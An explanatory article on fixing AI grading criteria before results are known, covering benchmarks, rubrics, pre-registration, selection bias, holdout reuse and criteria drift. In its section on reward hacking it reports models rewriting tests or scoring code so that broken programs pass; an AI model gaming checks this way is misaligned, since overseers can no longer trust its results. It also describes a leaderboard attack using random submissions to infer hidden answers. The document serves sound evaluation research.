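# Freezing grading criteria before outcomes are known in AI training and evaluation

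## What are grading criteria, and what does it mean to freeze them?

Grading criteria determine whether an AI model's output counts as good. They can be as short as a list of correct answers or as long as many pages of written principles. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own, can answer almost any question in almost any form, so developers and researchers need criteria to decide which answers earn credit. Freezing the criteria means fixing them, and the way graders apply them, before anyone who could change them has seen the outcome, which is either the model's outputs or the scores those outputs received.

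People often change criteria after that point. They may be fixing a plain mistake, or they may end up with a standard that suits the results they already have. Suppose a medical exam asks for a drug's main side effect. The reference answer is nausea, and a model answers headache. Whether the model deserves the point can depend on the facts about the drug, on what "main" means, and on what the graders decide to require after reading the answer.

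### Where criteria act

The most familiar setting is the benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark's criteria form an answer key, which contains reference answers or, for programming tasks, automatic tests that the model's code must pass. The grader that compares each response with the key may be a person, a simple program that looks for matching text, or a second language model, called a judge. If the key lists "nausea" as the answer, a response of "headache" earns no marks. The marks add up to a published score, usually the percentage of items correct. If the benchmark's maintainers later edit the key, the model's score changes even though the model has not, and its rank against competitors may change too.

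Answer keys suit questions with one right answer. For an essay or a page of advice to a patient, graders use a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, often weighted differently. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be in plain language, explicitly structured, divided into independent units, and checkable, so that a second evaluator would reach the same verdict on each unit. The most finely divided rubrics consist of yes-or-no propositions. For advice about our drug, these might be that the response names the main side effect, that it gives the usual dose, and that a layperson could follow it. Rubrics were first used for evaluation, but developers now also use them in training, where they convert the grader's verdicts into a number and use it to change the model.

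The criteria for both uses may come from a model spec, a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's spec as a target for both training and evaluation, and OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with it that covers as many of the spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI's spec usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead of what current models do. When training teaches a model something that contradicts the spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, and its staff may then adjust the behaviour or the spec. In principle, a benchmark's maintainers have the same choice whenever a model's answer disagrees with the answer key.

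### Reward and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy produces many rollouts, each a complete response or sequence of actions. A grader gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever the grader rewards, which is not always what the developer wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that most measures used in training are proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a model that should repair a program can instead rewrite the tests so that the broken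 program passes. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that outside evaluators have seen models modify tests and scoring code. When NIST judges whether an evaluation still measures what it should, it asks whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if no written rule forbade it. Written criteria express only part of that intent, and much of the trouble with changing them later comes from the part left unwritten.

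### What freezing fixes

Freezing grading criteria requires keeping both the text and the grader the same, because two graders can read the same words differently. For example, one may accept only "nausea" while another gives the point for "feeling sick". When a language model acts as the judge, the marks depend on its instructions and on the model version. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) therefore asks researchers who use such judges to commit in advance to the exact prompt and version, and to a procedure for cases where judges disagree or refuse to answer. Vaccaro also asks them to record the date they used any model accessed over the internet, since a provider may change a model's behavior without changing its name.

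How scores are combined matters just as much. Suppose one model's medical advice gives the right dose in plain language but omits the main side effect. Another model's advice names the side effect but fails on the other two criteria. If the three criteria count equally, the first model wins by 67% to 33%. If the side effect has a weight of three and the others have a weight of one, the second model wins by 60% to 40%, even though the criteria and verdicts are the same. Choosing which responses to leave out can have a similar effect. A team that drops every refusal from the count will publish a different number from a team that marks refusals as wrong, and Vaccaro notes that it is easy to make such choices after seeing which one gives the better result.

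Grading criteria need to be frozen before the outcomes are known, rather than by a particular date. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines pre-registering an analysis as committing to its steps without advance knowledge of the outcomes. It gives the example of an invented psychologist running an experiment on infants, some of whom fall asleep, which her plan did not foresee. If she has not yet seen any results, she can write down a new rule for sleeping babies without weakening the test. If she has seen them, the risk of bias rises, even if she reports the change openly. Likewise, an exam author who fixes an ambiguous question the evening before the first model is tested has still frozen the criteria in time.

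Freezing restricts the people who can change the criteria, so not everyone has to stay ignorant of the outcomes. Graders must read the outputs to grade them, and a judge model whose version and prompt are fixed can read every answer without changing the criteria. Freezing is harder with human graders who have room for interpretation, because applying a vague criterion and revising it can feel the same. Graders' tendency to revise their criteria as they read outputs is called criteria drift. Nosek and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to scramble the data so that researchers can examine its general shape and adapt their methods to it without learning how the experiment came out.

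Criteria are frozen with respect to a particular outcome. If maintainers repair an answer key after one model has taken the test, the change comes too late for that model but may still precede the next model's results. OpenAI acknowledges a case of this in its chart of Model Spec compliance, where newer models do better. The company attributes a small part of the difference to having measured older models against more recent policies. In training, it is harder to say whether criteria were frozen in advance, because every batch of rollouts is a new outcome. A rubric that developers fix before the run begins is frozen for the whole run. If they rewrite it halfway through, the new version precedes only the remaining batches, and those come from nearly the same model, so the developers already had a fair idea of what it would produce.

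A team can freeze its criteria privately, but then outsiders can't verify that it did. Pre-registration adds a dated public record. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: researchers specify their plan beforehand, post it where others can find it before they observe the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. The last feature stops a team from registering ten measures and publishing only the two that came out well.

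### Correction, clarification and change of standard

When someone changes the criteria, the kind of change matters. Suppose whoever wrote the medical exam misread the drug's prescribing information, and headache is both the most common side effect and the most troublesome. Replacing nausea with headache in the key is then a correction, because it fixes an error and makes the criteria match what the writer originally intended.

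Now suppose the author read the information properly. The drug gives many patients mild nausea, and it gives fewer patients headaches so bad that some stop taking it. "Main" could mean most common or most serious, and the author never considered the difference. Choosing between these readings is a clarification, which settles a case that the criteria didn't address or left ambiguous. The model that answered "headache" gains the point if the maintainers choose "most serious" and still gets nothing if they choose "most common".

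A change of standard changes what kind of output counts as good. For example, graders might begin to require a source along with the answer, even though the item doesn't mention one. An answer of just "nausea", which would have earned full marks last month, would then fail.

A record of edits does not always show which kind of change was made. Replacing nausea with headache is a correction if the author misread the prescribing information, but a clarification if "main" was ambiguous. Telling which it was requires knowing the reason for the edit, and the people who know it best often have an interest in the result. One test is to imagine showing the new wording to the item's author before any model had answered. The author would say that a correction states what the item meant all along, and that a clarification answers a question that had never come up, but would see a demand for sources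 as a new exam. The test is imperfect because anyone who wants to raise the standard can claim that a good medical answer always implied a source.

The kind of change is also separate from its timing. A correction can be right about the drug and still depend on the outcome, if someone checked the item only because a favoured model had got it wrong. A failure-only audit looks for grading errors only among answers that were marked wrong. It can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct.

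Model specs need clarification more than answer keys do, since they cover situations that nobody has met yet. OpenAI compares its own spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it. The company's usual reasons for updating the spec include ambiguities, where reasonable readings lead to different behaviour, and shifts in its behaviour and safety policies. Ambiguities call for clarification, while policy shifts can change the standard itself. OpenAI also argues that publishing the rules restrains change, because any change then has to be explicit. That is true of the text, but a grader's reading of it can shift without announcement.

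### Where the idea comes from

The practice of fixing criteria first comes from medicine. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces clinical trial registries to the 1960s, when they were meant to help researchers recruit patients. From the mid-1980s, medical researchers set up registries because trials that found no effect were going unpublished. Registration was still largely voluntary in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made it a condition of publication in its 11 member journals. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required researchers to register a trial at or before the start of patient enrolment, state the hypothesis, and define the primary and secondary outcome measures. Those measures are a trial's grading criteria. If a company registers one-year survival as its primary measure and later switches to a blood test that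 gives better results, readers can see the switch by checking the registry. In *L. Clinical Trials*, the committee now requires registration by the time the first patient consents, and it holds that registering a trial after the fact serves none of the purposes of a registry.

Psychologists named the problem well before most of them adopted the remedy. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as if it had come before them. *HARKing* (1998) reported survey data suggesting that at least some forms of the practice were common and that researchers widely disapproved of them, but it described whether the costs exceeded the benefits as a complex question. The matter became urgent after 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to support the existence of psychic powers. Critics objected to analyses that Bem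 had chosen after the fact and presented as planned, and some of them noticed that much of mainstream psychology was open to the same objection. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated a set of published studies. As Vaccaro recounts, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, with effects about half the size. These findings were central to what psychologists call the replication crisis.

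Pre-registration was among the main responses. Some of the first pre-registered psychology studies appeared on a public registry in 2012, and the journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports in 2013 (Wiseman and Watt, 2026, *Study preregistration*). In a registered report, referees review the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Ordinary pre-registration involves no such promise and usually no referee. A journal of parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, had already introduced an early version of registered reports in 1976 to keep experimenters from altering their hypotheses to fit the data. Most, but not all, later comparisons in psychology have found fewer positive results among pre-registered studies.

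AI researchers were slow to adopt these practices. The computer scientist Gundersen checked the submission rules of the twenty top-ranked AI journals and found that none offered registered reports. More than 250 journals did at the time, but hardly any were in computer science. One obstacle was that AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with a single deadline, which leaves no room for one review before the experiment and another after it. In 2026, Vaccaro was still arguing for pre-registration, but for experiments on how AI agents behave rather than for benchmarks, whose fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers less room to choose a convenient result. That reasoning holds only if the answer key doesn't change after the models have answered.

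## What goes wrong when criteria are chosen after the results are seen?

A team that chooses its grading criteria after seeing the scores will tend to choose criteria that produce good scores. Even if each criterion is reasonable on its own and nobody intends to cheat, the published result will be too high on average, and simple statistics shows by how much.

### Picking the best of several scorings

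Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and a benchmark contains 400 of them. The model probably won't score exactly 60%, because those 400 may be slightly easier or harder for it than usual. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance difference, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 0.0245, or 2.45 percentage points. The score will fall within 2.45 points of 60% about two times in three.

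Now suppose the team has five ways of scoring the model and publishes the highest score. Each would average 60% over many benchmarks, and luck affects each one independently. On average, the highest of five independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.163 standard errors above the mean, so the published score averages 60 + 1.163 × 2.45 = 62.85%. The team gains 2.85 points without improving the model. Choosing between two scorings would gain it 1.38 points, and choosing among ten would gain 3.77, so most of the inflation comes from the first few alternatives.

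Choosing which significance test to report after seeing the results causes a similar problem. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, and five independent tests have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of giving at least one. If the team publishes only the test that found a significant difference, readers will think the risk was 5%.

Real scorings usually inflate results less than this because they aren't independent. When five judges grade the same 400 answers, an easy set of questions raises all five scores together, so the team can benefit only from luck that differs between the judges when it chooses among them. If every pair of scorings has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain falls from 2.85 points to 0.90, and the chance of a false positive is between 5% and 23%.

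Choosing a scoring method after seeing the results can inflate a score even when the methods are correlated, if some are more lenient than others. If one judge gives credit for vague answers and would give this model 64% on average, choosing that judge adds four points however many questions the benchmark has. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, give an example involving evaluation harnesses, the software that presents a benchmark's questions and marks the answers. The language model Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, under one harness than under two others because of very subtle differences in prompt formatting. A developer who tries several harnesses and reports the best score is therefore choosing among scores that may be far apart. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices, including choosing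 the metric, the prompt or a subset of the questions after seeing results, but don't estimate how common any of them are.

### Why leaderboard winners are overstated

Selection also inflates scores when the criteria stay fixed but readers look only at the best of many models. The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually good, but it was probably also lucky in the choice of tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. The study repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full set. It then scaled the excess down, because luck matters more in a small sample than in the full set.

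By this method, the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, and in half of the benchmarks the excess was more than one point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders in a February 2026 snapshot were tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate their true level at 78.3%, which is 0.9 points lower. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The tasks could not clearly separate a leading group of 13 among the 173 entries.

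The estimate also illustrates how much correlation between entries reduces the inflation of the top score. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If those 13 entries were equally good and their luck were independent, the best score would be about 3 points too high. The estimated excess is less than a third of that. The 13 are probably not equally good, and several of the leading entries run on the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, so they are likely to succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

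To check their correction for luck in the choice of tasks, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winners' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. It covers only this kind of luck, so any selective reporting would inflate the scores further. Halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. The inflation was largest on a benchmark with 50 tasks and smallest on one with 988.

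### The garden of forking paths

These problems can affect even a team that computed only one score, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a more innocent procedure that they think is much more common. In that procedure, the researcher looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about which data to exclude and how to code the rest, and runs a single test. With different data, the researcher would have made different decisions that seemed just as sensible.

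In their notation, a test planned in advance is T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about how to analyse it. The common procedure is T(y; φ(y)), in which those choices depend on the data. A 5% false-positive rate describes how often a procedure would produce false positives over many repetitions of the study. The procedure includes the tests a researcher would have run on other data, so those tests affect the error rate even though nobody ran them.

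Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which Petersen and colleagues tested whether men's arm size was related to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the effect the researchers were looking for became significant only after they removed two questionnaire items. Those items agreed poorly with the rest, perhaps because they described European-style policies that Americans found unfamiliar. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but point out that the ones made here depended on the data. A maintainer who drops "unreliable" questions from a benchmark after seeing the scores is also making a choice that depends on the data.

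Gelman and Loken also discuss Daryl Bem's experiments on psychic powers. Bem told critics that he had hypothesized in advance that people would predict the positions of erotic images better than chance. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this. But if people had done worse than chance, Bem could have argued that arousal interfered with their powers, and a difference between men and women would also have fitted his theory. One scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, so a researcher who sets the scientific hypothesis in advance can still choose among the statistical ones after seeing the results.

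The same thing can happen inside an answer key. Suppose 20 of the 400 questions are ambiguous, like the question about a drug's "main" side effect, and the model's answer to each is right under one reading and wrong under the other. A grader who settled the readings beforehand without favouring either would give the model about 10 of the 20 points. If the grader instead settles each reading after seeing the answer, and finds the model's interpretation more natural for 15 of the 20 questions, the model gets 15 points, which raises its total score by 1.25 percentage points. The 20 ambiguities allow more than a million different answer keys (2²⁰), and the grader has used only one, in good faith. But the grader's leaning adds up over the 20 questions, whereas random luck would tend to cancel out.

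How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. Gelman and Loken expect little trouble where real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise. If one model beats another by 20 points, no reasonable reading of 20 questions out of 400 will reverse the order, but reading a few questions differently could reverse a half-point lead.

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much results can depend on a researcher's choices. It tested language models for anchoring, the tendency people have to let a number they have just seen (the anchor) pull their estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the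 anchor has no effect and usually lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for humans.

The results ranged from below zero, where the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defend the design in each case. They could even find three models from different companies that agreed and present them as a robustness check. The spread doesn't measure how often researchers would reach false conclusions, because some of it probably reflects real differences in how suggestible the models are. Vaccaro presents the results as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models are subject to anchoring.

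Some economists, including Horton, have argued that pre-registration adds little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions with AI agents in an afternoon, whereas the expense of recruiting human subjects limits how many they can try. Rerunning the published version can confirm its result, but it doesn't show how many other versions the researcher tried first.

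### Rankings that move while the models stay the same

Much of Vaccaro's variation came from the design of the experiment, but changes to the grading alone can also affect which model wins. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, regraded saved model outputs under different criteria. Their term "evaluation contract" covers the scoring function, the version of the answer key, the confidence threshold at which a prediction counts, the output format and the language of the prompt. Changing the format or language requires new outputs, but changing the other three does not.

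Most of their tests used systems that read a document and extract relations, such as which person works for which company. They compared 57 pairs of systems, each under two contracts, and the order reversed in 13. Ten of these reversals came from replacing each system's own confidence threshold with a single fixed one, three came from switching to a revised answer key, and none came from changing the scoring function. A larger check used TACRED, another relation-extraction benchmark, which annotators had later re-marked under the same guidelines. The new key reversed the order of 88 of the 990 possible pairs among 45 systems, or about 9%. In 40 of the 88, the two systems were within half a point of each other.

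Changes in order are concentrated among near-ties because a new key can change the order of two models only if the original lead is no larger than the two models' score changes combined. If model A leads model B by five points, and a new key changes A's score by two points and B's by one, A will still lead by two points even if its score falls and B's rises. Lu and colleagues also found benchmarks where a new key changed the scores considerably without changing the order. When they graded three programming models with a stricter set of tests, one model's pass rate fell from 79% to 66% on one benchmark, but it stayed in first place.

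The count of 13 reversals in 57 probably overstates the danger. The same systems appear in many of the comparisons, so the reversals aren't independent. The fixed threshold lowers some systems' scores by 47 to 61 points, and it seems to be rare in practice. Of ten published papers whose method Lu and colleagues could classify, seven used adaptive or learned thresholds and one used a fixed threshold. Lu and colleagues also had to retrain several of the systems, because the released versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. The TACRED result doesn't have this last problem, because it uses outputs that the benchmark's revisers released.

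The audit shows how hard it is to freeze a plan. Lu and colleagues registered their analysis on 3 October 2026 and then recorded 147 amendments to it. Some of the data already existed when they registered, and they classify the 13 reversals as exploratory. They kept the predictions that failed and dated each change, so readers can at least see which decisions came late. They also declined to judge whether the revised answer key for the document benchmark was an improvement. A reversal might mean that the old key was unfair to the losing system and the new one corrected this. The problem arises when the person choosing between the keys already knows which system each one favours.

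### Repairing only the failures

People who look for mistakes in an answer key usually have a reason to start with the answers that were marked wrong. A developer may believe that a failed answer was correct, while nobody complains about an undeserved point. Suppose a model answers 500 questions and truly gets 350 right, or 70%. The grader makes mistakes on 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It therefore fails 35 right answers and passes 15 wrong ones:

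| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| Truly wrong | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The recorded score is 330, or 66%. An auditor rereads all 170 failures, finds the 35 right answers among them and restores their points. The score rises to 365, or 73%, which is three percentage points above the true score. Every correction was right, but the score is too high because it still includes 15 undeserved points among the passes. If the auditor had also reread the 330 passes and removed those 15 points, the score would have been 350, or 70%.

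In this example, the failure-only audit reduced the error from four points too low to three points too high, but such an audit can also increase the error. If the grader had wrongly failed only 2% of the right answers, the recorded score would have been 350 − 7 + 15 = 358, which is eight answers too high. Correcting those failures would again have produced 365, which is 15 too high. After a complete failure-only audit, the excess always equals the number of wrong answers that the grader passed.

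Weaker models therefore benefit more, because they give more wrong answers for the grader to pass by mistake. With the same 10% error rate, a model that truly gets 250 right ends up with 275, five percentage points too high, while one that truly gets 450 right ends up with 455, only one point too high. The effect is larger if only one developer asks for an audit. Two models that both truly get 70% right would each start at 66%, and the audited one would finish seven points ahead. Fixing an item's reference answer for everyone would narrow that gap, because the other model would also gain credit if it had given the same right answer. Error rates near 10% are realistic, at least for answer keys. Leech and colleagues cite errors in more than 9% of MMLU.

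### Learning from the same test set many times

Even with a perfect, unchanged answer key, test scores can become less reliable if developers keep using them to improve their models. Machine learning researchers usually set aside some data, called a holdout, to test a model on examples that played no part in building it. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this works only while the model is independent of the holdout. Once a team changes its model because of a holdout score, the next score partly measures how well the team has adapted to those particular examples.

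*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this on data with no pattern in it. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and combined 500 of the strongest into a single classifier. No classifier could do better than 50% on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to choose its attributes.

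Hardt considers pre-registration, the remedy of planning everything in advance, too restrictive for most modern data analysis. The alternative is to let analysts make whatever choices they like but limit what they can learn from the holdout. Thresholdout, a method proposed by Dwork and colleagues, does this by putting a program between the analyst and the holdout. Whenever the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

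With a threshold of four points, for example, the program would return 72% for a model that scores 72% in training and 70% on the holdout. For a model that scores 80% in training and 70% on the holdout, it would return roughly 70% and use up one unit. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that analysts can't work out the contents of the holdout from a series of results close to it. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record.

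Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-data experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer got a falsely high score. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so their results go beyond the formal guarantee.

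Competitions need something simpler, because competitors mainly want to know their best score so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Suppose a team's best score is 70% and the margin is one point. If its next model gets 70.6%, the board still shows 70%, so the team can't learn from the small difference. If a later model gets 71.4%, the board shows 71%, rounded to the nearest point. With this margin, a team can see at most about a hundred improvements, however often it submits. This limits how much the team can learn about the hidden answers, and the paper's proof depends on that limit.

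An ordinary leaderboard reveals much more about its hidden answers. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A competitor submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The kept sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score is high on the leaderboard's questions but about 50% on any others.

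On an ordinary board, the error from this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The Ladder guarantees that the best displayed score differs from the true best by at most an amount proportional to (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. With 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 13%. The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with ten accounts would need a test about ten times as long.

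Competitors who are not trying to attack a leaderboard may do little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed, and the original scores showed little sign of overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who react only to clear improvements already behave much as the Ladder would make them. Similarity between models also limits overfitting, for the same reason that choosing among correlated scorings inflates results less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers tend to make such similar predictions that a test set can be reused more times than the standard theory suggests.

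The Ladder assumes that the scoring rule stays the same. Thresholdout is more flexible because it accepts any function that assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, such as a rubric applied to a fixed model's outputs. In principle, a team could try many versions of a rubric and get a reliable estimate of how the model would score under each one on new examples. But the team would have to write every version without reading the holdout answers, and a maintainer investigating a disputed item can't avoid reading them.

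## Can graders say what they want before they see any answers?

Freezing criteria works well only if someone can write good ones before reading the answers. That seems manageable for an exam question about a drug's side effects. But when people grade a page of dietary advice, they may discover what they want only when they read an answer that lacks it. Criteria written in advance would then be incomplete, and graders would do better to clarify them as they read.

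### How criteria drift got its name

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people grade a language model's work. All nine had built software on such models. In the sample task, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known entities in each, such as people or companies, and described each entity in a sentence. Its instructions were not to extract hashtags as entities. The participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks for the answers.

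They used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built for this job. GPT-4 first reads the task's instructions and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample answers good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version whose verdicts best match the user's marks and shows how closely the two agree.

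Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they had not foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant, who said "It's hard to know until you see it," noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and wasn't sure whether the rule about hashtags covered both.

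Settling the hashtag question clarifies an ambiguous instruction. Two other participants read it in opposite ways: one did not want Nike extracted if the tweet said "#Nike", while the other wanted the company's name without the symbol. Moving from "all" to "most" changes the standard, because the original wording was clear and the new wording passes answers that the original would fail. Shankar and colleagues count both as criteria drift.

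The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular answers they saw. They compare this to courts, which never completely settle the law because new cases keep arriving. Nine short sessions, nearly all on the same task, can't establish that this is true of grading in general, but they do support the weaker claim that people who write criteria from the instructions alone will miss some they care about.

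### What experts add after reading

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tested that weaker claim in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by comparing criteria written before and after reading answers. In 2024, they collected criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and five language models. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks, such as giving dietary advice for Crohn's disease or a hint to a student stuck on an equation. Participants then read three answers to each task, written by different models, and revised or added to their criteria.

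The experts could say a good deal in advance. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. Reading the answers then prompted two kinds of new criteria. Some dealt with faults. For example, after an answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Others dealt with presentation. The dietitians had written no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding beforehand, but afterwards they each wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

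Seeing the answers also made the groups' criteria more similar. After reading an answer that opened by stating whether a cereal was a good choice, one dietitian added a criterion requiring that. The language models did this even more, mostly turning features of the answers into criteria and adding none for what was missing. One model added a criterion that answers explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian who had read the same answers added an instruction not to use the term "glycemic index".

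### Taking the criteria from the answers

If people find their criteria by reading, software could do some of the reading for them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool built on this principle. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of texts and gives reasons for each preference. Attune combines those reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can then edit the criteria, drag a text to a different score or type instructions.

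Eight experts in fields including medicine, law and education tried Attune for about an hour each. They checked the criteria near the start, made a few changes and rarely went back to them. This is some evidence against the idea that criteria never settle, although an hour is short and Attune had already drawn the criteria from the texts. One participant who was scoring essays liked having criteria from the start, because it is easy to be harsh on the first few essays without a rubric, or with one that someone else wrote beforehand.

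Attune can only find qualities that appear in the texts. If no essay in a batch cites a source, Attune is unlikely to propose a criterion about sources. Some participants added a criterion of their own, saw that none of the texts met it, and felt reassured that Attune's list was complete. But a criterion that every text fails may be the most important one.

Chopra and colleagues also measured how often Attune's scores matched those of experts. On 86 simulated patient records from a mass-casualty exercise, Attune matched the correct severity score 60% of the time when given only a short description of the task, compared with 36% for a conventional scoring prompt. Given the dataset's written scoring guidelines as well, Attune rose to 86% and the conventional prompt to 78%. The conventional prompt with ready-made guidelines therefore did better than Attune with criteria taken from the records.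 The same was true for student essays, by 41% to 18%, and the two tied at 56% on a set of product searches. This comparison probably favors the guidelines, since the experts may have followed them when they set the correct scores. Even so, Attune did not recover everything in the guidelines from reading the patient records and essays.

### Do criteria improve, or do the answers sway the grader?

Graders who revise their criteria may be working out what they wanted all along, or they may be adjusting to the particular answers they happened to read. Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on other data.

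The studies include apparent examples of each. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet was applying existing professional knowledge that the answer brought to mind. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" shifted their standard towards what the model could already do, although "all" may have been stricter than anyone needed. The convergence between groups fits both explanations because everyone read the same three answers to each task, which could have revealed a shared need or pushed them all in the same direction.

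Grading experience doesn't guarantee better judgement either. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. By the second, they were paying more attention to references, but they tended to trust answers with many references, whether or not these were genuine or relevant. Language models that revise rubrics may have a similar weakness. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that when a model family revises a rubric and is also graded with it, the rubric can take on that family's own standard.

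Some apparent drift may be noise rather than learning or influence, because people often mark the same thing differently on different days. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them. A researcher's score for this idea had to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be clearly distinguishable from noise. The average change was 0.44 points and was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave about the same weight to originality, clarity and the other qualities in both rounds, so their marks could change a lot without any clear change in their criteria.

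The repeated idea also served as a check on progress. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the system that selected AI-generated ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points without having changed, so the higher score was not evidence of improvement. The drift studies had no repeated item, so they can't separate a change in the criteria from ordinary unsteadiness. Unsteadiness can't explain all of their results, though, because some participants said they wanted different criteria.

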